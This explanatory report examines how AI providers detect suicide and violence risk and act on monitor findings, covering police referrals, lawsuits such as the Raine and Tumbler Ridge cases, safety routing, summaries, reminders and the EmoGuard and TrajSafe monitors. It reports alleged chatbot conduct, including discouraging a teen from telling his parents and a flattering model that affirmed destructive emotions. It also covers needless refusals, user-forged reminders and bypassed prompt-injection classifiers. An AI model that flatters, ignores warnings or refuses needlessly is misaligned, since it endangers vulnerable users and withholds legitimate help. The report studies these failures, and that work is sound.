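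A referral to law enforcement can lead to a user's detention. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes news reports about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

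The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is right, but if it is wrong, a man lost 54 days of freedom because of what he typed to a chatbot. The lawyer's complaint also shows why how much information to share depends on who receives it. A friend can check on someone without a transcript, but investigators and courts need the whole exchange to judge what a person meant.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, or about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. This low rate suggests a high threshold. But Rijo points out that the company didn't break the referrals down by country or type of threat, compare them with earlier quarters, or say how many led to arrests or charges. The total also doesn't show how many referrals were false alarms.

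### Do these interventions reduce harm?

The published evidence on these features is thin. Anthropic says on its help page that studies "consistently show" that crisis counselling reduces distress, but it doesn't name any. Even if the claim is right, it concerns people who speak to a counsellor, and many people who see a banner never do.

A banner can reduce harm only if the user notices it, decides to use it, reaches a trained person and comes away less likely to hurt themselves. Clicks measure only the early steps. Suppose 1,000 people at risk see a banner, 50 click it and 20 of those speak to someone. The 5% click rate would not show whether those 20 people were safer afterwards, or whether they would have called anyway. Counting clicks can also miss benefits, because some people may remember the number and call a week later from another phone.

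Anthropic doesn't send conversations or account details to helplines or Koko, and users can make a safety plan without an account. These privacy protections are good for users who fear exposure, but they mean the company can't simply follow up to learn whether the banner helped. To find out, researchers would need volunteers who agree to answer questions later or share their health records.

Anthropic says that safety plans are widely recommended. That is some reason to offer them, but it doesn't show that a plan made alone in five minutes, in response to a chatbot's banner, works as well as one made with a clinician. The evidence for Trusted Contact is also indirect. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide, but no trial of the feature. Lockman told NPR that anything connecting people to others should help in theory, but that she wants to see research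 on its impact before believing it saves lives. The focus groups Whiteside described show what some people want, which is useful for design but is not evidence of fewer suicide attempts.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim for police referrals, saying they are making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo found that the company supported this with links to two news reports, one on the Brazilian case and the other on a cyberstalking case in Florida. A few individual cases can show that police acted on a referral, but not how often an attack would otherwise have happened. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report citing the German newspaper Bild, says OpenAI told the FBI about a man's threats against his former girlfriend. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning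 firearms. This gives her some protection, but nobody can know whether he would have attacked her.

A provider could gather better evidence without leaving anyone unprotected. It could show everyone the standard banner, randomly offer half of them something more, such as a safety plan or help messaging a friend, and compare suicide attempts among volunteers in the two groups. Among the highest-risk outpatients in the prediction study described earlier, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days. If the volunteers had a similar rate, a trial would need about 6,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction. Detecting the same reduction in suicide deaths, at a rate of 0.26%, would require about 135,000 people in each group.

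ChatGPT has enough users at risk that a trial of whether an intervention reduces suicide attempts looks feasible, even if few agreed to take part. A trial measuring deaths would be far harder. Providers could also compare people who score just below the threshold for intervention with those who score just above it. The two groups are probably much alike, so a difference in their later outcomes would suggest that the intervention had an effect. This method needs no random assignment, but it still needs data on what happened to people after they closed the chat.

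### The Raine case

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. According to Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. They also allege that weekly flags rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025, and that ChatGPT's memory recorded his age.

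These scores measure confidence about a message's content, not the chance of a suicide attempt, but a rising series of flags from a user known to be 16 is much stronger evidence of risk than a single message. If the allegations are accurate, a rule that counted flags across the account could have sent the case to a human reviewer well before his death.

The parents also allege that detection failed. According to their complaint, the last image Adam uploaded received a self-harm score of 0%, despite months of earlier signs. A monitor that combined scores over time could have detected the risk from those earlier signs.

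The main dispute here is over what happened after the flags. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports the family's allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how severe the conversations were but did not end them. The family also says that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and that it advised Adam against telling his parents about an earlier attempt.

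OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI also argued that his "misuse" of the product had caused or contributed to the harm.

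Both sides' counts could be accurate, in which case the system repeatedly detected risk and responded many times with the same kind of action. Telling someone to seek help is a reasonable first response. But after dozens of such messages and a rising number of flags, there was little reason to expect that another message would be enough. A different action was needed, such as human review or contact with his parents. OpenAI introduced parental controls only in autumn 2025, after Adam's death. Whether they might have helped is a separate question from whether the company was legally at fault for not having them sooner.

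The Raines' lawsuit is one of 13 that a San Francisco judge ordered to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that another judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side in August 2026. That order dealt with how to run the litigation and did not decide whose claims are right.

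A newer lawsuit concerns a death that occurred after parental notices were introduced. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegations that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that the company never alerted them. If their account is accurate, there was time for even a slow human review. But only parents with linked accounts receive notices, so these parents may not have been able to get one.

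### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. The company's automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the attack, the company discovered that the user had used a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

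British Columbia's government gives a different account of the review in a lawsuit described in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. It alleges that the reviewers concluded she posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leadership declined to make one. If that is true, the monitor and the reviewers both worked, and the failure was in leadership's final decision.

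OpenAI's ban on the shooter's account had little chance of containing the danger. It removed one route to ChatGPT but did not change her intentions or circumstances. The company also could no longer monitor her until she used another account, which it failed to connect with the first. A ban does nothing for a user who, according to the judge in the case, "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" (*CityNews' U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

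O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago", so that staff could refer a case even if the user had not discussed a target, means and timing. She said OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. Her letter came only 16 days after the attack, so the change probably came before it. If so, OpenAI either did not re-examine accounts it had already banned or re-examined this one without referring it. A provider that lowers its threshold can also apply the new one to old cases, or at least to the most serious.

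OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. The Next Web (2026) notes that these commitments are voluntary and that the company can reverse them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. In October, OpenAI promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

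*Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that witnesses filed 30 more lawsuits in one week, and that British Columbia's premier blamed the filings on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation. The province sued on 21 September, seeking its costs and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

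In November, OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The company argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations and that it had no duty to warn the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). It also says that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On 3 December, the judge ordered the chat logs released with limited redactions. They are due to be unsealed on 8 December, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The judge has scheduled a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's request to have the case heard in British Columbia.

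A referral would not have required knowing the exact target, though the attack looks harder to predict because the school does not appear in the messages. Global News also cites a report by the magazine Mother Jones that OpenAI had banned the first account for discussing an attack on a well-known shopping mall.

To judge OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, one would need to know about every account that looked similar in June 2025, not just the one whose known outcome makes it easy to conclude that OpenAI should have called. Suppose a looser rule would have sent 2,000 people to the police that year, and one of them later carried out an attack. The public would hear much more about that person than about the other 1,999, who might include novelists, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts, along with some who really were dangerous.

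The alleged recommendation by OpenAI's own reviewers weakens this defence. If they judged the risk credible at the time, they did so without hindsight. But it would still matter how often reviewers made the same recommendation about people who never hurt anyone.

How the police would have responded to a warning is also uncertain. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the attacker had a history of mental health contacts with the police. Officers might have combined OpenAI's warning with what they knew and taken stronger action, or they might have visited once more and found no grounds to act.

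OpenAI's promised safety reports could answer part of this if they gave the number of accounts reviewers considered for referral, the number they referred, and what the police found in each group. The company has committed to publish "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it has not said which measures it will include.

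## How does a monitor's finding change the model's responses?

A provider can use a monitor's finding to change the assistant's next reply by switching to another model, adding a note or instruction to the text the assistant reads, giving feedback on a draft or on the next reply, or stopping the exchange. Helpline banners, human reviewers and trusted contacts do not change that reply.

If a traveller makes a despairing remark and asks twenty messages later how high a bridge is, the monitor might connect the two messages and flag the second.

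If the provider switches models, a second model answers the bridge question. It may have had more training on distress, or it may reason for longer before answering. But it reads the same transcript as the first model, including the cheerful replies about hotels.

If the provider adds a note, the same assistant answers, but its input now includes a line right next to the question recording that the user earlier said they saw no reason to carry on. If the user said this in another chat, the note may be the only way for the assistant to learn of it.

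Feedback goes further by including advice on how to respond, such as asking how the user is before giving any figures. The monitor can send this advice before the assistant writes, or wait for a draft that gives the height and send it back for rewriting. Waiting takes longer but lets the monitor assess an actual reply.

If the provider stops the exchange, the traveller gets no answer from the assistant. The provider has to show something else, as Grow Therapy's coach does when it pauses the conversation and displays a crisis line.

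### Safety routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in early September 2025 that it would switch models when ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, which is called *safety routing*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*, the conversation would go to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI said their responses were safer and more consistent. The Decoder thought it unclear whether the switch would make a difference, though reasoning models had been far less likely to reinforce dangerous beliefs on a test called Spiral-Bench.

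Later that month, users noticed that a model they hadn't chosen was answering some of their messages. On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025). Turley said ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. The system decided separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but The Decoder reported that it gave no notice otherwise.

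Routing one message at a time limits the effect of a false alarm to a single reply. But it could fail the traveller. If the router relied mainly on the words of the latest message, it would send the despairing remark to the more careful model and the bridge question to the ordinary one. Turley didn't say how much of the earlier conversation the router used.

Many paying customers were angry because they had picked a particular model but could not turn the routing off or easily see when it happened, Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, many experts and users welcomed the safety features, but some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

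In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025), a ChatGPT user, tried to find out what triggered the switch between models. Lex examined 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona called Nexus, using technical data that recorded which model had replied. GPT-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", but a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me".

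This is good evidence that harmless messages could trigger the router, but 48 exchanges from one user can't show how often it happened. Lex concluded that the router was screening for emotional attachment to the assistant. If so, the switch may have been deliberate, since OpenAI treats emotional reliance as a safety concern. Praise for a named persona is still very weak evidence of dependence.

Turley responded by comparing the system to the existing practice of sending harder questions to reasoning models, and OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the feature. The comparison doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. Users have to suspect a switch before they can ask about it, and because routing works message by message, a different model may be answering by the time they ask. OpenAI could have put a small label on each routed reply with little loss of safety.

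The complaint about choice is harder to resolve. Some of the angriest users were attached to GPT-4o, and an update to that model in spring 2025 had made it so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions. Some of the people routing was meant to protect would probably want to turn it off. That is a reason to keep routing compulsory when there are clear signs of a crisis, but it hardly justifies switching models because a user said "amazing".

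In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and began routing sensitive parts of conversations to it instead, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* quotes the company's explanation that GPT-5 Instant now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions. The switch would then have mattered mainly to people who had chosen another model, since anyone already using GPT-5 Instant would have seen no difference.

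On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* says the change also ended the routing of distressed users to specialised models. An unnamed source said the slow reasoning models had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI said free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that their new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks.

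If the default model handles distressed users as well as the model they would have been sent to, those users have lost nothing. But the decision shows the weakness of making distress routing depend on a general feature for choosing models. When OpenAI withdrew that feature over speed and user preference, it also withdrew a safeguard.

The router stayed active for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI has since changed its default model, and there are no later public accounts of distress routing, so it is unclear whether a paying user's distressed message still goes to a different model.

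A provider can be more open about switching models. Anthropic sends some questions addressed to Claude Fable 5, on topics such as cybersecurity, to Claude Opus 5. In Opus 5's published system prompt, *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells the model that this may have happened and gives it an explanation to pass on to confused users. This routing is based on the topic, not the user's state, but a system that routes users based on distress could provide the same kind of explanation.

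### Safety summaries

Switching to another model can't give that model information from a chat it has never seen. The safety summaries OpenAI described in May 2026 are meant to provide that information. Suppose the traveller made the despairing remark on Monday and asks about the bridge in a new chat on Wednesday. With a summary of Monday's remark, ChatGPT could answer the question more carefully.

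A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. OpenAI says they are short and factual, and that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and don't serve as a general memory for personalising replies. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much of the earlier conversation might matter and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

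OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context and to notice warning signs that build up within a conversation. It then measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in difficult simulated cases, and reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

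GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI ran the tests itself and didn't publish the scores from before or after the changes, so the size of the gains is hard to interpret. If a 39% improvement is relative to the old score, it could mean a rise from 20% safe responses to 28%, which would leave most responses unsafe, or from 60% to 83%.

It is also impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the summaries, because OpenAI reports the combined effect of the summaries and the new training. Both probably contributed to the results across several conversations, but training alone could have raised the score by making the model more cautious about ambiguous requests in general. The 50% gain in single conversations suggests that training can have a large effect, since a summary of earlier chats adds little there.

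OpenAI compared ChatGPT's responses with and without summaries in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between them. This suggests that the summaries do little harm to ordinary conversations. A similar comparison on dangerous cases, like OpenAI's later test of GPT-6 Astra, would have shown how much the summaries help.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI concluded that they were generally accurate. But an average of 4.34 could mean that two-thirds of the ratings were 4 and the rest were 5, which would be a minor problem. It could also mean that about one in six was 1 and the rest were 5, in which case ChatGPT often received badly wrong information about people in apparent danger.

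### Reminders in long conversations

A provider can also insert instructions that apply to the current chat. Anthropic's published system prompts list six reminders or warnings that it may send to Claude when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. Judging by their names, most concern subjects other than the user's state, such as images, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The most relevant is the *long-conversation reminder*, which Anthropic adds to the end of a user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions as a chat gets longer.

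For the traveller, such a reminder could repeat the instruction not to give information about bridges to someone who has mentioned distress. Claude may be more likely to follow the rule when it appears close to the question. But the reminder wouldn't necessarily include the fact that this user had mentioned distress, so Claude would also need the finding about the user.

Adding the reminder to the user's message creates a security problem because users can write fake reminders. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.7, therefore tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message if the text encourages Claude to act against its values. It also states that real reminders will never reduce Claude's restrictions.

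This is a sensible defence, but it means that once the provider has used a reminder to ask Claude for more care, the provider can't easily use a later one to say that the user has recovered and Claude may relax. To undo a mistaken finding, the provider would do better to remove the original reminder from the conversation than to add a second one contradicting it.

Users react to these reminders much as they do to routing. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* describes a pattern in which the tone of a productive session turns critical, distant and suspicious after the reminder appears. Users could see the instructions in Claude's displayed reasoning, realised that the system was assessing them, and began discussing that instead of their work, and some then left.

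The article is a strongly worded critique with no measurements, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. Long conversations also differ from short ones in other ways, and some users may have disliked a reply that was right to challenge them. To test the reminder's effect, researchers could continue the same long conversations with and without it, then have clinicians and ordinary users rate the replies without knowing which were which.

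### Advice from EmoGuard

Two research systems test what happens when a monitor gives the assistant specific advice. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is one of them, designed for chatbots that play characters. The researchers first measured the problem by having simulated patients talk to four popular Character.AI characters, including the Joker and a domineering chief executive, Alex Volkov.

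GPT-4o played the patients, each with a written profile of beliefs and behaviour based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Three patients had depression, three had delusions and three had psychosis. Each patient had eight conversations of ten rounds with every character, in each of two conversational styles. Before and after each conversation, the simulated patient filled in a standard questionnaire, and the researchers counted any rise in the score as deterioration.

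*EmoAgent* reports deterioration in more than 34.4% of simulations. That figure is the lowest of six averages, for depression in one of the two styles. The average for depression in the other style was 44.8%. The averages were 40–48% for psychosis and 92–95% for delusion.

These rates probably reflect the test's design more than how human users would respond. A one-point rise in score counted as getting worse, and another model steered conversations towards sensitive subjects to probe for weaknesses. The simulated patients also used the chat history when they answered the second questionnaire. The experiment compared the characters with one another but not with a neutral partner, so some of the simulated patients might have got worse whoever they talked to. That is a serious possibility because nearly every conversation about delusions ended in a higher score.

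The monitor, EmoGuard, reads the conversation after every three turns. One component looks for distress, a second looks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where to take the conversation. A fourth combines their outputs into short advice that fits the character. In one example, the advice was for the character Alex Volkov to use a calmer, slightly less detached tone and talk about the value of close relationships.

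If the traveller asked about the bridge right after one of these checks, the assistant would answer using advice based on the earlier turns. EmoGuard would not take the question into account until its next check, which might be two replies too late.

Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard on two combinations of character and style that had produced relatively high rates of serious deterioration, which they defined as a rise of at least five points on a 27-point depression scale. With EmoGuard, the rate fell from 9.4% to zero for the character Alex Volkov and from 4.2% to zero for Possessive Demon.

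The result is encouraging, but the samples are small and the rates are unstable. When the researchers chose these two combinations, they reported serious deterioration rates of 29.2% and 8.3%, so the rates had fallen by at least half before they applied EmoGuard. Each of those earlier rates came from 24 conversations, where a single case would be 4.2%. Finding no cases in 24 conversations is also compatible with a true rate of about 12%. The researchers didn't test EmoGuard on delusions, where the measured deterioration was most common.

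### Advice from TrajSafe

The second system has been tested more thoroughly, though on users who want to cause harm. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) trained a small monitor called TrajSafe that advises an assistant without changing its parameters. Before each reply, TrajSafe reads the conversation and either does nothing or writes an instruction for the assistant. The instruction can be to ask what the user intends, limit what the reply contains, steer towards a safer goal or refuse.

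The researchers first taught TrajSafe the available actions from examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the monitor tried several pieces of advice at the same point and the conversation continued separately from each. This showed which advice led to a better outcome. The reward for a whole conversation was:

R = (1 − λ)(1 − h) + λs

Here h is the harmfulness of the conversation from 0 to 1, s is a score for intervening the right amount, and λ is 0.5, so h and s count equally. With a malicious user, s is 1 for one or two interventions, falls by 0.3 for each additional one, and is 0 if the monitor never intervenes. With a harmless user, s is 1 if the monitor never intervenes and at most 0.3 if it does.

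The monitor learns to intervene only when its advice changes the outcome, because extra interventions lower its reward. If a conversation with a malicious user ends without harm, the monitor receives a reward of 1 if it intervened twice but 0.7 if it intervened four times. If it interrupts a harmless five-turn conversation once, it receives 0.62 instead of 1.

The tests used 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios that were not in the training data. Another language model played the user.

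| Assistant | Harmful conversations, alone | Harmful conversations, with TrajSafe | Needless refusals, alone | Needless refusals, with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% | 0.8% | 12.3% | 15.1% |

TrajSafe intervened on 27–40% of turns with malicious users but only 5–6% with harmless ones. It increased the average time per turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds in a test with the Llama model. On tasks from a separate benchmark, it cut the share of the Llama model's conversations that were harmful from 73% to 15%.

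A monitor needs to learn when to give advice as well as what advice to give. When Guo and colleagues prompted a model to act as the monitor without training it, it gave advice on about 95% of turns, even with harmless users. Despite this advice, the Llama model produced harmful answers in 55% of malicious conversations.

The researchers also tested classifiers that inserted a standard warning after a flag. When one of them, GPT-oss-safeguard, checked only the user's message, the assistants needlessly refused in 53–62% of harmless conversations. When it also checked the assistant's response, this fell to 17–35%, but harmful conversations became somewhat more common with all three assistants. This supports waiting to check a draft response when false alarms are the main worry. If a single unsafe answer could be fatal, checking only the user's message might be worth the extra refusals.

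These results may not apply well to users in distress. In TrajSafe's training, every user was either malicious or harmless, and any advice about a harmless user lowered the reward. A grieving person has no harmful goal, so the same reward would discourage the monitor from suggesting a gentler reply. Developers would need to reward the monitor for helping the person, perhaps using ratings from clinicians, but help is much harder to score than whether a conversation produced malware.

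The advice a monitor should give the model may also differ between a suspected criminal and a user in a mental health crisis. Asking a suspected criminal about intent is a sensible first step. But Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 told Claude not to ask safety assessment questions if it suspected a mental health crisis, and to express concern directly instead. The July prompt for Opus 5 no longer contains that rule. A monitor that recommended such questions would have contradicted the April prompt but perhaps not the July one, so a developer has to update the monitor and the assistant's instructions together.

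### Stopping the exchange

Claude has a tool for ending a conversation, which Anthropic designed mainly to handle abusive users. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that Fable 5's prompt let Claude use the tool after one warning if a user mistreated the model. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool. When Willison asked the model about it, Claude described unpublished instructions that seem to make the tool a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation and a clear warning. A model's description of its own instructions may be wrong.

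In these cases the assistant ends the chat because of the user's behavior. A monitor could instead end it because of the user's apparent state, which would require different safeguards. An abusive user can keep the chat open by heeding the warning, but a user in despair can't stop despairing because a chatbot has warned them. The warning would only tell them that they are about to lose the conversation.

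A milder option is to shorten the replies. According to Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, saying less is safer when a conversation feels risky. Shorter replies are less likely to include a harmful detail, and they keep the conversation open. But a curt reply after twenty friendly ones could feel like a rejection to the traveller, so the assistant would need to stay warm while saying little about the bridge.

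### When the connection fails

A monitor that detects distress accurately can still make the conversation worse if its finding reaches the assistant in the wrong form. For example, a mistaken note can outlast the message that caused it. Suppose a novelist asks about fatal overdoses on Monday, and a summary records that the user may be planning suicide. If the novelist asks on Thursday how much paracetamol to take for a headache, ChatGPT might withhold the dose and offer a helpline, and the novelist would not know why.

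Under message-by-message routing, the same mistake might have affected only Monday's reply. If notes came from a monitor whose flags were right 12% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, about seven in eight notes would be about people who weren't at risk. OpenAI's actual rate is unknown, and its limits on when ChatGPT uses a summary should reduce the harm.

The wording of a note can also limit the harm. "The user asked about fatal overdoses for a novel" is true whatever the user's condition, and ChatGPT remains free to interpret it. "The user is suicidal" presents the monitor's guess as a fact, and every later reply may build on it. OpenAI was therefore right to make the summaries factual, provided that the model writing them includes context such as the novel.

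TrajSafe shows that even advice for a single reply can mislead an assistant. On a test of professional knowledge, the monitor sometimes mistook a medical exam question for a real consultation and advised the assistant to refer the user to a specialist. This changed the overall score by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. But a medical student who asks such questions every day would encounter the mistake far more often than someone who asks the test's full range of questions.

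Sudden changes of tone are another danger. After an hour with a warm, playful assistant, a user may get a formal, cautious reply because another model wrote it or a reminder changed the instructions. The Decoder notes that users attached to GPT-4o had already complained about GPT-5's "coldness". To a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts, the change could seem like a punishment for saying so. This is plausible, but neither the complaints nor the published tests measure it.

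The assistant can make the change less abrupt by continuing in the same voice and raising its concern directly. Under Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, for example, Claude should raise its concern kindly if a mental health problem becomes clear during a conversation, and avoid going back over its own earlier behaviour. This may avoid confusing a distressed user with a lecture, but if Claude endorsed a false belief earlier and never says that it was wrong, the user may keep believing it.

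Finally, the assistant may not act on the finding. Anthropic tells Claude to follow the long-conversation reminder when it is relevant and otherwise to continue normally. This protects users from needless caution, but it leaves the decision with the assistant, whose judgement may have already failed. Claude could also doubt a genuine reminder because it is wary of tagged text.

The TrajSafe experiments suggest that models often give harmful answers despite a monitor's warnings, at least when the models are weaker. GPT-oss-safeguard inserted warnings on 76% of turns with malicious users, yet the Llama model still gave harmful answers in 30% of those conversations. Some warnings may have come too late, and others may have been too vague. A developer can separate these causes by taking conversations that the monitor flagged correctly and generating the reply to the same message with and without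 the warning. If both replies are equally unsafe, better detection won't help until the developer changes the warning or trains the assistant to use it.

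## Should detection be a separate component or the model's own judgement?

A monitor's warning is useless if the assistant ignores it. Developers might therefore prefer to train the assistant to detect risk itself, since it has to write the reply anyway. The argument for a separate monitor is that an assistant that misjudges a user will probably also reply badly, and without a monitor nothing else will catch the mistake. The choice depends partly on how often a monitor catches the cases that the assistant mishandles, which published studies barely measure.

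### The case for a separate monitor

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, argued that companies need to build a separate system if they want to detect problematic behaviour. His reason, reported in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), is that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of a person while talking to them, whereas AI systems are "just literally having the conversation".

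This contrast is too sharp, since an assistant trained to notice distress does form some estimate of the user's state. But without another component, nobody can set a threshold on that estimate, count its errors or connect it to a human reviewer. Leyton-Brown doesn't think a separate system would be reliable either. He expects false flags like those from automated reporting of child abuse images, which wrongly flagged parents who had photographed their child in the bath.

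A separate monitor can also stay the same while the assistant changes. An auditor can then run it on the same test conversations every year, and the developer can correct it without retraining the assistant. Wallace's *The Missing Safety Layer for Mental Health AI* gives the example of Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended in June 2023 after it advised people who said they had eating disorders to cut calories. Its original, rule-based version had undergone clinical review, but a technology partner then added generative AI without the association's knowledge, and no outside check caught the change.

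Wallace, a psychologist who advises companies on mental health AI, also points out that an assistant's safety instructions are in the same text as the user's messages, so a long or manipulative conversation can weaken them. A monitor outside the conversation keeps its own rules and records. As evidence, he cites tests in which attackers fully bypassed Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. But both products are classifiers that run separately from the assistant, so these tests show that a separate safeguard can be easy to fool. He wrote the article partly because of discussions with a company that sells separate safety software.

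A separate monitor can combine evidence from several chats and act outside them, which might have brought the Raine case to human review. It can also provide a second check when the assistant is wrong, as ASTRA does for an AI therapist's replies. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent, overlapping layers of defence so that if one fails, others still work.

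### The case for the assistant's own judgement

Suppose a user writes, "I buried my father on Friday and I don't know how to go on." A monitor has to score this message and either flag it or not, while an assistant can ask what the user means. If they are dreading an empty house, it can talk about that. If they are thinking of suicide, it can offer a helpline and ask whether anyone is with them. It can also make smaller adjustments, such as slowing down or returning to the subject later.

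The assistant also usually has the most context, including the user's earlier messages, the task they are working on and anything its memory feature supplies. A classifier that sees only the latest message could easily flag a novelist's dialogue or ordinary grief.

Detecting risk may also be easier than responding to it. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social media posts about suicide and self-harm. They varied whether the model received a label describing the post and whether it received a response protocol that clinicians helped write. Another model, without being told the condition, checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

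On the largest dataset, labels alone made faulty replies significantly more common in four of the eight models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%, even though the model refused to engage far less often. The new faults in some models included suggesting irrelevant support services and escalating needlessly. The protocol alone significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both labels and the protocol, 1.9–3.3% of replies on the largest dataset had a fault, but most of the improvement came from the protocol.

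This is a serious problem for any monitor that only passes the assistant an at-risk label. It is weaker evidence against monitoring in general, because most of the posts in that dataset came from a forum about suicide, so the label added little to what the models already had. A note about a despairing remark in another chat would give the assistant new information.

A separate monitor may also give developers false reassurance. They might release a weaker assistant because they expect the monitor to catch its mistakes, or credit the monitor with improvements it didn't cause. Wallace makes the second error. He calls the evidence for separation "striking" because the mental-health app Ash produced much less harmful content than general-purpose models. But *Beyond Simulations* ran those comparisons with Ash's separate classifier and banner switched off, so they can't explain the difference.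 It more likely comes from how the company trained Ash's own model, which supports integration.

### How each side can reply

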